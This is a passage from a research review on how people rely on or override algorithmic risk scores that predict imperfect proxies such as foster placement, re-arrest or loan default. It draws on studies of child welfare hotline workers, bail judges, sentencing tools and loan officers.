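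Explaining what information an AI adds may help people more than explaining what information it lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested an explanation that highlights the information a model adds to people's own judgment of a house's price. With the model that had more to add, the prediction and this explanation together reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the prediction alone and 5.9 for the prediction with a standard explanation. The gain is small, and the label is again the sale price, so the result has little bearing on what people do when a tool predicts the wrong target.

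### Do people notice a poor target?

Holstein's participants could discover what their model lacked because they saw the right answer after every practice house. In their comments, 80% mentioned at least one of the hidden facts. Hotline workers can't learn about a poor target this way. Any feedback they get may be news of a placement, which can make a tool that predicts placement look better than it is.

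People may struggle even with the easier task of judging how well a tool predicts the record. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants' ratings of the score's accuracy did not rise with its actual accuracy in any version, including the one with feedback. Their confidence also did not rise with their own accuracy. People are therefore unlikely to notice a poor target from outcomes alone. They could still notice it if they were told what the tool predicts and considered whether that is what they care about.

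None of these experiments directly tests the conjecture by Guerdan and colleagues that people may disengage and over-rely on a tool with a poor target. The nearest evidence is from Holstein's participants, who knew that the model had a different flaw, a missing fact. Those who were constantly reminded of it did not give up and copy the model. However, people can correct for a missing fact fairly easily, for example by raising the estimated price of a house with an extra bathroom, and it is harder to know how to turn a forecast of foster placement into an estimate of the danger a child faces tonight.

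Distrust isn't always the best response to a poor target either. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies this with mathematics and simulations instead of human participants. In one example, Alice chooses among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. A map app that doesn't share her preferences offers her only the best and the worst. She can tell these apart, so she picks the best route every time. An app that ranked the routes exactly as she does would offer the best two and leave her at 90%.

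This depends on the app making mistakes that Alice can easily spot, and on the best route still being among the options. A risk score doesn't narrow a list in this way. The example still shows why an experiment should check whether people make better decisions, instead of assuming that anyone who distrusts a poor target has judged well.

### What the experiments leave out

| Experiment | Varied how good the target was? | Did people know things the model lacked? | Did other aims count? | Could past decisions have shaped the data? |
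|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, 2019 | No | Race and gender, in pretrial cases | No | Yes |
| Green and Chen, 2020 | No | Race and gender, in pretrial cases | Yes, for deciders | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues | No | No | Only in the judges' records | Yes |
| Holstein and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

Selective labels limit both of Green and Chen's experiments, which used data only on released defendants and funded loans. The 2020 experiment was about government loans for people who struggle to borrow affordably, but its loan records came from Lending Club, a private peer-to-peer lender, so the data may leave out some of the applicants such a scheme exists to help.

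The stakes and pace also differed from those of real deployments. Participants' answers did not affect whether anyone got a loan or went to jail. In Fogliato's experiment, the average bonus was $3.37 and the typical assessment took 10 seconds. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check and could not continue. Green and Chen argue that lay participants can still be informative, because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases, and earlier experiments like theirs found behaviour close to what researchers have seen among judges. That is a reason to take the direction of their findings seriously, but it is less help in predicting how a worker will respond to a target over several years, when outcomes arrive late or not at all.

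### How to test whether distrust is justified

None of these experiments separates justified distrust of a tool's target from aversion to algorithms, and a reliance score can't separate them either. Suppose a tool predicts a proxy perfectly, and the proxy matches the true outcome in 80 of 100 cases. One person overrides the advice in 20 cases, mostly those where it is wrong about the true outcome. Another dislikes algorithms and also overrides the advice in 20 cases, whether it is right or wrong. Both get the same reliance score.

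| | Discerning person | Averse person |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the advice is truly right (80 cases) | 4 | 16 |
| Overrides when the advice is truly wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 4 |
| Under-reliance, measured by the proxy | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy, measured by the proxy | 80% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 92% | 68% |

To tell these people apart, researchers need a task with both a proxy and a reliable record of the truth. Hotel reviews could provide both if researchers also asked website moderators which ones they would remove. Participants would try to spot the fakes. One tool would predict whether a review is fake, and another whether a moderator would remove it.

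The researcher could begin with reviews on which both tools and a human adviser give the same advice. The researcher would then randomly assign each participant to be told that the advice came from a tool or from the human adviser, and that it was about fakes or removals. Every group would see identical advice, and all four descriptions would be true if the adviser had answered both questions.

If people follow the tool less than the human adviser on both questions, that points to an aversion to algorithms. If they follow advice about removals less than advice about fakes, regardless of who gives it, they are responding to the target. If they spend less time on each review and follow the advice more often when it is about removals, that would support Guerdan and colleagues' conjecture.

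This would show whether people distrust the target, but not whether their distrust improves their decisions. To test that, the researcher could add reviews where the moderators' verdict differs from the truth, such as rude but genuine reviews that moderators would remove. All participants would see the removal tool's advice, but only some would learn what it predicts. Their distrust would improve their decisions if they overrode more of the tool's wrong advice than the other participants did, without rejecting much more of its good advice.

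The same experiment could resemble the hotline more closely if participants returned over several months and learned only what the moderators had decided. It would still leave out intervention effects, because a participant's decision about a review cannot change whether the review is fake.

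## Child welfare: decision records and what workers say

Workers at the Allegheny hotline have used a tool whose prediction target is debatable since 2016, and researchers have studied both their decisions and the reasons they give. Much of the evidence on child welfare tools comes from this one office, although *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 US states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare.

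### The tool since 2016

The county launched the first version in August 2016 with two models, one predicting foster placement and one predicting re-referral, meaning another report to the hotline. The software displayed only the highest score any child in the report received from either model. A worker who saw a score of 16 could not tell from the number whether it meant a likely placement or a likely re-referral.

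If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the software displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label. A supervisor could still screen the report out but had to document the reason.

In November 2018, the county switched to a second version that predicted only placement. This version dropped public benefits records, added birth records and a broad category for the type of allegation, and introduced the low-risk protocol. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) dates the third version to July 2019 and describes it as still the most recent. The county has also changed the ages and scores that trigger the low-risk protocol.

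The best-known studies of decision records cover the first version, but the workers researchers interviewed in July 2021 were using a later one.

### Wrong scores on the screen

For about the first year and a half, workers sometimes saw the wrong score because some database queries returned zeros instead of the facts on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen, using records up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

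| Referrals | Share that the hotline investigated |
|---|---|
| All with a mandatory screen-in label | 66% |
| Those with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Hotline staff followed the label less often when it was mistaken, even though rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. The 66% includes mistaken labels, so the gap between how often staff followed correct labels and mistaken ones must be larger than 9 points. Scores that were too high made a difference only at the top of the scale, while scores that were too low made a clearer difference.

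In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed. The correct score still predicted placement or another report. If a computing error made the software display a 12 for a family that should have had a 17, a worker who investigated was acting in line with the tool's correctly calculated score. We can't tell from this whether the same worker would resist a correctly calculated score that predicts the wrong outcome.

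Resisting a poor target is probably also harder. The fault garbled facts that workers could look up in the county's records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. Workers have no record of how much danger a child is really in, so they can't check a poor target the same way.

Workers may not have noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the score and read the file carefully would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score is calculated from the file. This would also explain why, among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, the hotline investigated about the same share whatever score the software displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

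That result is hard to reconcile with the rise in the investigation rate after the tool was introduced. The hotline investigated 58% of such referrals before the tool and 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. If the displayed score made no difference to these referrals, it is unclear how the tool caused the rise. Perhaps having a score at all prompted workers to examine the records more closely.

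De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the hotline's decisions with a later decision in each case. After an investigation, a different worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the rest. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, investigators never see the score, so they were not just copying it. Their decisions are better evidence that the hotline chose well than agreement with a recalculated score. But they are still decisions by the child welfare system, and they exist only for families that the hotline chose to investigate.

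The workers in this study had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who joined later would do as well. By July 2021, four of the nine call screeners researchers interviewed had never worked without the tool.

### Workers compared with the tool alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. For the tool's decisions, they made up a rule under which the hotline investigates every report scoring 15 or more and no others. They applied the rule to reports from August 2016 to May 2018, leaving out those where workers had no choice.

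The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that some children's identification numbers contained errors and recommended a different way of excluding families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis with new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

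| | Original data | Updated data |
|---|---|---|
| Black–white gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black–white gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Black–white gap, workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding still held, but workers "reduced" the gap only in comparison with a rule that nobody followed. In the updated data, their own gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points with it, so they may have made decisions much as they had before. Cheng and colleagues mention this possibility.

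The choice of 15 as the cut-off also matters. In the original data, the tool's gap was larger than the workers' at every cut-off from 10 to 20, but 15 gave the second-largest gap. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because the rule would then screen in about as many children as workers did. In the original data the two rates were roughly equal, with the rule screening in 62% of Black and white children combined and workers 58%. In the updated data the rule screens in 59% and workers 47%, so the rates no longer match.

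A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if children in one group are in danger more often, the hotline should investigate more of their families. Cheng and colleagues say they did not separate warranted differences from unwarranted ones. Doing so would require a better measure of danger than placement.

The accuracy figures are the most relevant to reliance. A decision to investigate counts as right if the child enters foster care within two years or someone reports the family again within two months. A decision to screen out counts as right if neither happens. By this measure, the workers' departures from the rule first appeared to lower accuracy by 4.5 points, but in the updated data they appeared to raise it by 2 points, although the workers had changed nothing. A manager with the first dataset would have told workers to follow the tool more closely, but the updated data would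 have given no reason to. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say whether the workers or the rule is more accurate, even at predicting the tool's own targets.

All four figures are also close to 50%, the score expected from a coin toss. Experienced workers who have read the file and heard the caller probably judge danger better than that. The low figures are more likely due to the measure, which counts an investigation as a mistake if the visit ends the danger and nobody calls again. The measure also scores the rule's hypothetical decisions by what happened after the workers' actual ones. When workers screened out a child whom the rule would have screened in, the child was less likely to have the placement that would have made the rule's decision count as correct.

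### What workers say about the target

Decision records show that a supervisor screened out a family with a score of 19, but not why. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. Over two visits, they saw seven screening recommendations and 14 supervisor decisions made with the tool. Cheng and colleagues also report interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors from two visits within two weeks. The two papers share most of their authors and evidently draw on the same fieldwork, so they count as one set of interviews.

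Several workers said that the tool did not predict what they were trying to judge, which was whether a child was safe now or in the near future. One said that the risk of removal within two years was not "super relevant" to the decision. One screener said they ask the people who report families whether there is food in the fridge and whether the children have sheets on their beds.

Four screeners and one supervisor objected to using placement as a sign of abuse or neglect. One claimed that most placements in these cases come from conflict between parents and children, not from abuse. Cheng and colleagues left that claim for others to check. Another pointed out that the hotline's involvement raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

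The complaint about the two-year horizon is distinct from the complaint about placement itself. The county chose the horizon to make workers consider long-term risk as well as immediate safety. If the county is right that long-term danger should count, a worker who considers only immediate safety also misses part of the true outcome. Some workers accepted the idea in principle but were unsure how to combine a two-year forecast with what they had just heard on the phone. The objection that placement is not the same as harm would remain even if everyone agreed on the horizon.

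Guerdan and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that workers override the tool partly because of the outcome it predicts. The interviews support this, but less strongly than one might expect. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they based overrides mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which someone made it, which are mostly facts the tool lacks. The mismatch between what the tool predicts and what workers try to assess seems to explain their general view that the score had little relevance better than it explains particular overrides.

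The table shows four examples from the two papers. The last column is an interpretation, since real reasons are often mixed.

| Score | What the worker knew or thought | Worker's response | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A relative who might pose a danger was visiting the child | Screen in | Missing information |
| High | The score seemed to reflect the father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child | Screen out | Missing information |
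| High | A teenager was missing school but was not in danger | Regard the score as wrong | Wrong target |
| 20 | The child was already in custody, so an investigation would be no use | Screen out | Other aims |

The second and fourth cases would look the same in a log. Placement records might support either decision or neither, and would not show whether the worker's reason was good.

Supervisors who reject a mandatory screen-in have to write down why, and a researcher could in principle compare those reasons with what happened later. But the notes may not be very informative, because workers found writing them tedious. One supervisor considered it a waste of time because nobody usually acknowledged having read them.

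### Pressure to agree

Several workers believed they should not disagree with the tool too often. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often supervisors overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but in some months they felt they had exceeded one. Some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgment, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

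An override rate is calculated without outcome labels, so a poor proxy can't distort it. But it can still do harm if workers think managers want it low. An agency's records don't distinguish a worker who follows a score under pressure from one who finds it convincing. If a placement follows, the evaluation counts both decisions as appropriate reliance.

Workers' accounts of their own reliance aren't always accurate either. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched this screener switch from screening a family out to screening it in after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low for the mandatory label. Someone using only the interviews would have underestimated the tool's influence.

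The workers also believed that they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They had got used to it and given up hope that their feedback would improve it. Of the findings in the child welfare studies, this is the closest to Guerdan and colleagues' conjecture that people may disengage from a misaligned tool and over-rely on it. But the workers blamed how managers responded to them, so the same might have happened with a tool that had a perfect target.

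### Reasons that may be wrong

Interviews show what workers were thinking, but not whether they were right. In a few cases, we can check workers' beliefs about the tool against its documentation, and only some of them match.

Workers were broadly right that the score tends to rise with earlier reports about a family and with the number of adults. But some thought that any additional person would raise it, although additional children lower it slightly. Some also thought that families on public benefits got higher scores, although the tool had stopped using benefit records in 2018. They may have been partly right, because the tool still used other records that are more common among poorer families, such as those from public mental health services.

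These beliefs affect decisions. A worker who thinks the tool has exaggerated a family's risk because the family receives public benefits may discount a reasonable score. The override would look principled in an interview, even though it rested on a mistaken belief about the tool.

Workers have few ways to correct such beliefs. The county deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Some experimented, for example by running the tool with and without a particular relative, and screeners used to bet on what score a family would get. This taught them something about how the tool behaves, but not whether it was right. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool arrived, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations. If that remained true, they would have had little chance to learn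 to predict placements, as Paul did in the worked example, or to find out which of their overrides had protected a child.

The interviews have another weakness as evidence of what explains the racial gap. Three to five years after the decisions, the researchers showed workers statistics like those in the study and asked what they made of them. Some said they consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they had paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Both accounts are plausible, but the workers may have been interpreting statistics they had just seen rather than remembering how they had decided.

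### Newer studies

Transcripts of discussions avoid some of these problems because people give their reasons while deciding. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues used recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool that also predicts removal within two years. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports, and some teams could see the score. Only two decisions changed in response to a high score.

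Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that caseworkers rejected algorithms on principle. Caseworkers mostly explained away scores that differed from their own judgment. A score that matched the team's view may still have made people more confident without changing the decision, which would be harder to see in a transcript. Caseworkers may also have preferred reasons that sounded professional, because colleagues and a camera were present. The companion randomised trial also found modest effects.

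The Douglas County scores also show why placement is an odd standard for judging decisions to investigate. At the time of the study, a child with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years. A 35% chance of something serious enough for a court to remove a child may be an excellent reason to visit. But if we treat a 20 as advice to investigate, and count that advice as wrong when no placement follows, it will be wrong about two times in three, and a team that always follows it will appear to over-rely on the tool. Below a score of 9, the chance was under 5%, so almost every investigation of these families would count as under-reliance. By this standard, most investigations are mistakes whatever the score, even if the tool's probabilities are exactly right.

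Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the Allegheny tool. They studied about 80,000 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, the hotline was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by about 3.3 points, mainly among high-scoring reports, while the hotline investigated nearly the same share of reports overall. The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

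This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule instead of with the workers' own past decisions. The tool could have narrowed the gap when workers used it, even if it would have widened the gap by deciding alone. The size of the change is harder to reconcile with the updated figures from Stapleton and colleagues, in which the gap fell by less than a point. Those figures count children instead of reports, start in 2015 instead of 2010, and don't adjust for changes in the kinds of reports received. Any of these could explain the difference.

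The before-and-after comparison assumes that the gap in investigations would have stayed the same without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before 2016, which supports that assumption. For removals, they could also use a comparison group, because Pennsylvania law requires the hotline to investigate certain allegations of abuse regardless of the score. Two of those colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so a replication would be valuable, but their involvement is not a reason to dismiss the result.

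They also report that both false positives and false negatives fell for Black and white children, and interpret this as an improvement in welfare. But they define these errors by later removals, so they show that the hotline's decisions came to match removals more closely. We would expect this closer match when workers start using a tool that predicts removals, whether or not children became safer. An outcome closer to harm would be more convincing, such as hospital stays for injuries, which *Better Together?* (2025) examined in a randomised trial.

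## Decision records from courts and lenders

Courts record whether a defendant appears for a hearing, and lenders record whether a borrower repays. These outcomes are closer to what courts and lenders care about than foster placement is to a child's safety. But both fields have selective labels, because the outcomes are recorded only for defendants whom a judge released and applicants whom a lender funded.

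Much of the research that directly addresses this problem is about judges. Many courts assign cases almost at random, which helps researchers a great deal, and *Man and machine* points out that missed hearings and new offences are comparatively clear benchmarks for a forecast.

### How well re-arrest stands in for offending

For a violent crime to be recorded as a re-arrest, someone usually has to report it, and the police have to find and arrest a suspect. US victim surveys suggest that a little under half of violent crimes reach the police, and by the FBI's count police solve a little under half of those they know about. The two sources don't cover exactly the same crimes, but together they imply that very roughly one violent crime in five leads to an arrest.

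Re-arrest measures reoffending more reliably among people who offend often. If each offence carries a 20% chance of arrest, someone who commits five has a 67% chance of showing up in the data. It is a less reliable measure for someone who may commit one serious attack, which is often what worries a judge.

The missing offences would matter less if police missed them evenly. Some evaluators of risk tools have used arrests for violence, hoping these reflect offending more accurately than arrests in general. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this with police records of violent offences in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. It compared how likely Black and white offenders were to be arrested and found that both the size and direction of the difference depended on the kind of crime. Arrest rates also varied widely across places and offences.

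So a judge can't apply a simple correction to a score. Arrests may overstate the danger from Black defendants for one offence in one city but not for another. The police records also leave out crimes that nobody reported, so they can't show whether reporting is uneven too. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, observe that most tests for racial bias in these tools nonetheless treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending.

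Missed hearings don't have this problem, since the court itself notices who is absent. *Man and machine* recommends putting more trust in studies that use such outcomes, because these outcomes depend less on how many police officers a district has. Missed hearings are still an imperfect sign of flight, and they give little information about danger.

### How well default stands in for creditworthiness

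Default has a big advantage over re-arrest because the lender sees every missed payment. The label is about as accurate as a label can be for whether a borrower fell seriously behind on a particular loan. It also measures something the lender cares about.

Default is an imperfect measure of the borrower, since a disaster or a recession can make careful people default. The terms of the loan also affect whether someone defaults. Suppose a borrower can spare $350 a month and borrows $10,000 over three years. At 10% interest the payments are $323 a month, and the borrower repays. At 30% they are $425, and the same borrower defaults. If a loan officer is worried about an applicant and overrides a tool to charge the higher rate, the override may cause the default that seems to justify the worry.

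Default is also an imperfect measure of the lender's loss. If the borrower on the 30% loan stops paying after two years, the lender has already collected about $10,190, more than it lent. If the borrower stops after two months, the lender loses almost everything it lent. Both loans count as defaults, but an officer who approved the first against the tool's advice may not have lost the bank any money, at least before counting the bank's own costs.

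And applicants who never got a loan have no default label at all, though some of them would have repaid.

### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges with an algorithm despite the missing outcomes. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper and are nearly identical to the published ones. The data covered 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm predicted missed court dates because judges are supposed to consider only the risk of flight under New York law.

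Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed court. Release decisions alone can't show whether the judges misjudged the risk or knew it and accepted it because they thought jail was so harmful.

Differences in leniency can, and the method goes like this:

1. Group cases by courthouse, month and day of the week. Within a group, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who happened to be working, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.
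2. Sort the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 83% of defendants and the next fifth about 76%.
3. Take only the people whom the most lenient judges released. All of them have a recorded outcome.
4. Have the algorithm "jail" the riskiest of these people, one after another, until its jailing rate matches that of the stricter judges.
5. Compare the missed court dates that remain with those in the stricter judges' own cases.

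The algorithm only ever jails people whom a judge released, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. With the same extra jailing, the algorithm would have cut missed dates by 20.1%, or it could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. A judge who differs only in being stricter should start by jailing the riskiest defendants whom more lenient judges release. The algorithm's extra detainees could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' extra detainees did.

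If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting danger that isn't in the file, the people they release will be safer than their files suggest, and the judges' skill will be wrongly attributed to the algorithm. Kleinberg and his colleagues tested for this by training a model on the defendants lenient judges released and using it to predict outcomes in stricter judges' cases. The predictions fitted well, which would not be expected if the lenient judges were better at spotting such danger.

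In a second simulation, the algorithm made every decision, so it released some people whom judges had jailed. This time the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved, and they assumed it would be like similar defendants whom judges had released. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% with no extra jailing, or jail 42% fewer people with no extra missed dates. The researchers then made the assumption least favorable to the algorithm, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates was then 58% as large as before, and the reduction in jailing was 44% as large.

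### Changing the outcome

This study is relevant to proxies because Kleinberg and colleagues also scored the algorithm on outcomes it had not learned to predict. These tests address omitted payoff bias, which could arise here because the judges might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent something worse.

| Outcome | Rate among all released defendants | Rate among the riskiest 1% (by predicted missed court date) | Change if the algorithm decided, same jailing rate |
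|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 15.2% | 56% | −24.7% |
| Any re-arrest | 25.8% | 62.7% | −11.1% |
| Re-arrest for violence | 3.7% | 6.1% | −15% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | 1.9% | 4.8% | −13.3% |

The algorithm still beats the judges when the outcome is arrests instead of missed court dates, but by roughly half as much. An algorithm trained to predict arrests for the most serious violent crimes could cut those arrests by 57% and also do better than the judges on missed dates. The pattern also held in national data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 urban counties, where most judges are supposed to consider public safety as well as flight risk. There the algorithm could have cut missed dates and re-arrests combined by 18.8%.

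The researchers also tested whether the judges benefited from information missing from the case records. They trained a model to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts of each case, without outcomes. If a defendant's manner in court told judges something useful, they should have done better than the model, which had no access to it. They did worse. To get the 9.9% cut in missed dates, the model would have needed to jail 4.7 percentage points more defendants, while the judges jailed 6.6 points more. Models that imitated one judge at a time also did better than the judges, presumably because an imitation averages out a judge's day-to-day inconsistency.

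The New York judges never saw this algorithm's predictions, though, so they weren't overriding it. They had only a recommendation from a six-item checklist, and seem to have given it modest weight. The study shows that judges rank defendants poorly, but it can't show how they would use advice from a better tool.

### Judges who could see the advice

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommended detention for anyone with the top arrest score. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

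A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but wants to release more people will often override the tool without misjudging anybody. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked whether the 85% whom the tool ranked safest would have behaved better than those the judge released.

Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers again used differences between judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges release 80% and others nearly all. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant below that score went free. Repeating this at different scores gave the tool's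 expected misconduct rate at any release rate.

On average, misconduct among the people whom the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The 90% estimate is more precise, and it changed little when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

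The other 10% or so overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also didn't differ in experience, sex, race or party politics. The only background difference was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The weaker and better judges did differ in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The weaker judges gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and set money bail more often. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges said they considered mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail.

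Better judges were also more likely to require treatment or counselling as a condition of release. If treatment prevents some missed hearings and arrests, it accounts for part of these judges' advantage, and they may be less exceptional forecasters than they appear. The source of the advantage hardly matters to defendants, but it does matter if the aim is to teach other judges when to override.

### Young defendants in Virginia

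Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to help judges decide which convicted people could safely avoid prison. *Man and machine* reports that age, employment, marital status and race predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges were lenient with them. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) notes that young people's sentences would have become longer if judges had followed the tool.

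This leniency looks like repeated error when reoffending is the measure. But if the judges thought that youth reduces blame, a more accurate record of offending wouldn't show whether they were right.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep people out of prison. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending was slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That is a large assumption if judges imprison people partly for reasons that aren't in the score, and *Man and machine* treats the simulation as tentative.

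Youth is the sympathetic example. In the same study, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score.

### Money bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 it added a recommendation that judges not set money bail for defendants below a cut-off score. Judges could override the recommendation, and according to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, the median judge did so for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points.

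Some defendants avoid jail after an override by paying bail. The median judge released only 37% of this group without money bail, but 67% were eventually released. Judging whether an override was a mistake therefore requires knowing how the bail affected the defendant's finances as well as the chance of a missed hearing.

Judges had the risk scores long before recommendations were added in 2011, so the economist Alex Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendations. Albright's paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that they raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges used the tool only to learn about risk, adding a recommendation to a score they already had should have changed nothing. Albright's explanation is that a judge who frees someone on official advice gets less blame if that person is arrested again.

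So a judge, like the hotline workers who felt pressure to agree, can follow a tool more often without changing their mind about anyone's risk.

Pruss reports Albright's earlier finding that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in release.

The poor proxy does not easily explain that. A judge who thought that police arrest Black people too readily would discount Black defendants' scores, and would be more lenient with them than with white defendants who had the same scores. The Kentucky judges did the reverse. The proxy could justify their decisions only if the scores *understated* the danger from Black defendants. The results of Fogliato, Xiang and their co-authors are varied enough that this might be true for some offence somewhere, but it would be strange to assume it across a whole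 state.

### Why judges say they ignore a tool

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and almost all ignored it. The commission also found no effect on sentences in its early analysis.

During this tool's development, critics told the commission that arrest was a poor and racially skewed measure of crime, and the commission switched from predicting re-arrest to predicting reconviction. Reconviction is a better target, but a conviction still normally begins with an arrest, so the switch removes some weak cases without adding any of the crimes that police missed. The switch evidently didn't persuade the judges.

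Their reasons had little to do with the forecast. After years of protest, the commission had reduced what the tool showed judges to a small box. The words "Additional Information" in the box meant that the defendant was at either low or high risk, without specifying which, and that the judge might want a background report before sentencing. Some counties ordered such reports routinely and others rarely, whatever the box contained. Judges had also been poorly informed about the tool. Even strong supporters of risk assessment did not find this version useful.

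Pruss thinks that neither distrust of algorithms nor distrust of the target explains this well. It is also unclear what "correct advice" would be here, because a researcher can't tell from a reconviction three years later whether the judge should have asked for a report.

The interviews have limits. Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, 15 agreed to talk, and they were probably more interested in such tools than most. Judges who say a tool is useless may also have other reasons for not using it. Pruss cites ethnographic work by Angèle Christin, who found that legal professionals resisted using a pretrial tool partly because managers could use it to monitor them.

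### Loan officers' overrides

A bank's records contain the same kinds of overrides, but they are easy to misjudge. Suppose a tool would decline a group of applicants because it estimates their chance of default at 20%. An officer picks 50 of them to fund anyway, and six default. The officer chose well, because the tool's estimate implied ten defaults. But a manager who compares this 12% default rate with an 8% rate on the bank's other loans may conclude that overrides lose money. Whether the bank should have made the loans depends on the interest it charged.

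Even this assumes that the 20% was right, which selection bias makes doubtful if the bank has rarely lent to such people.

Overrides in the other direction have no repayment record, and an analyst has three common ways to deal with them:

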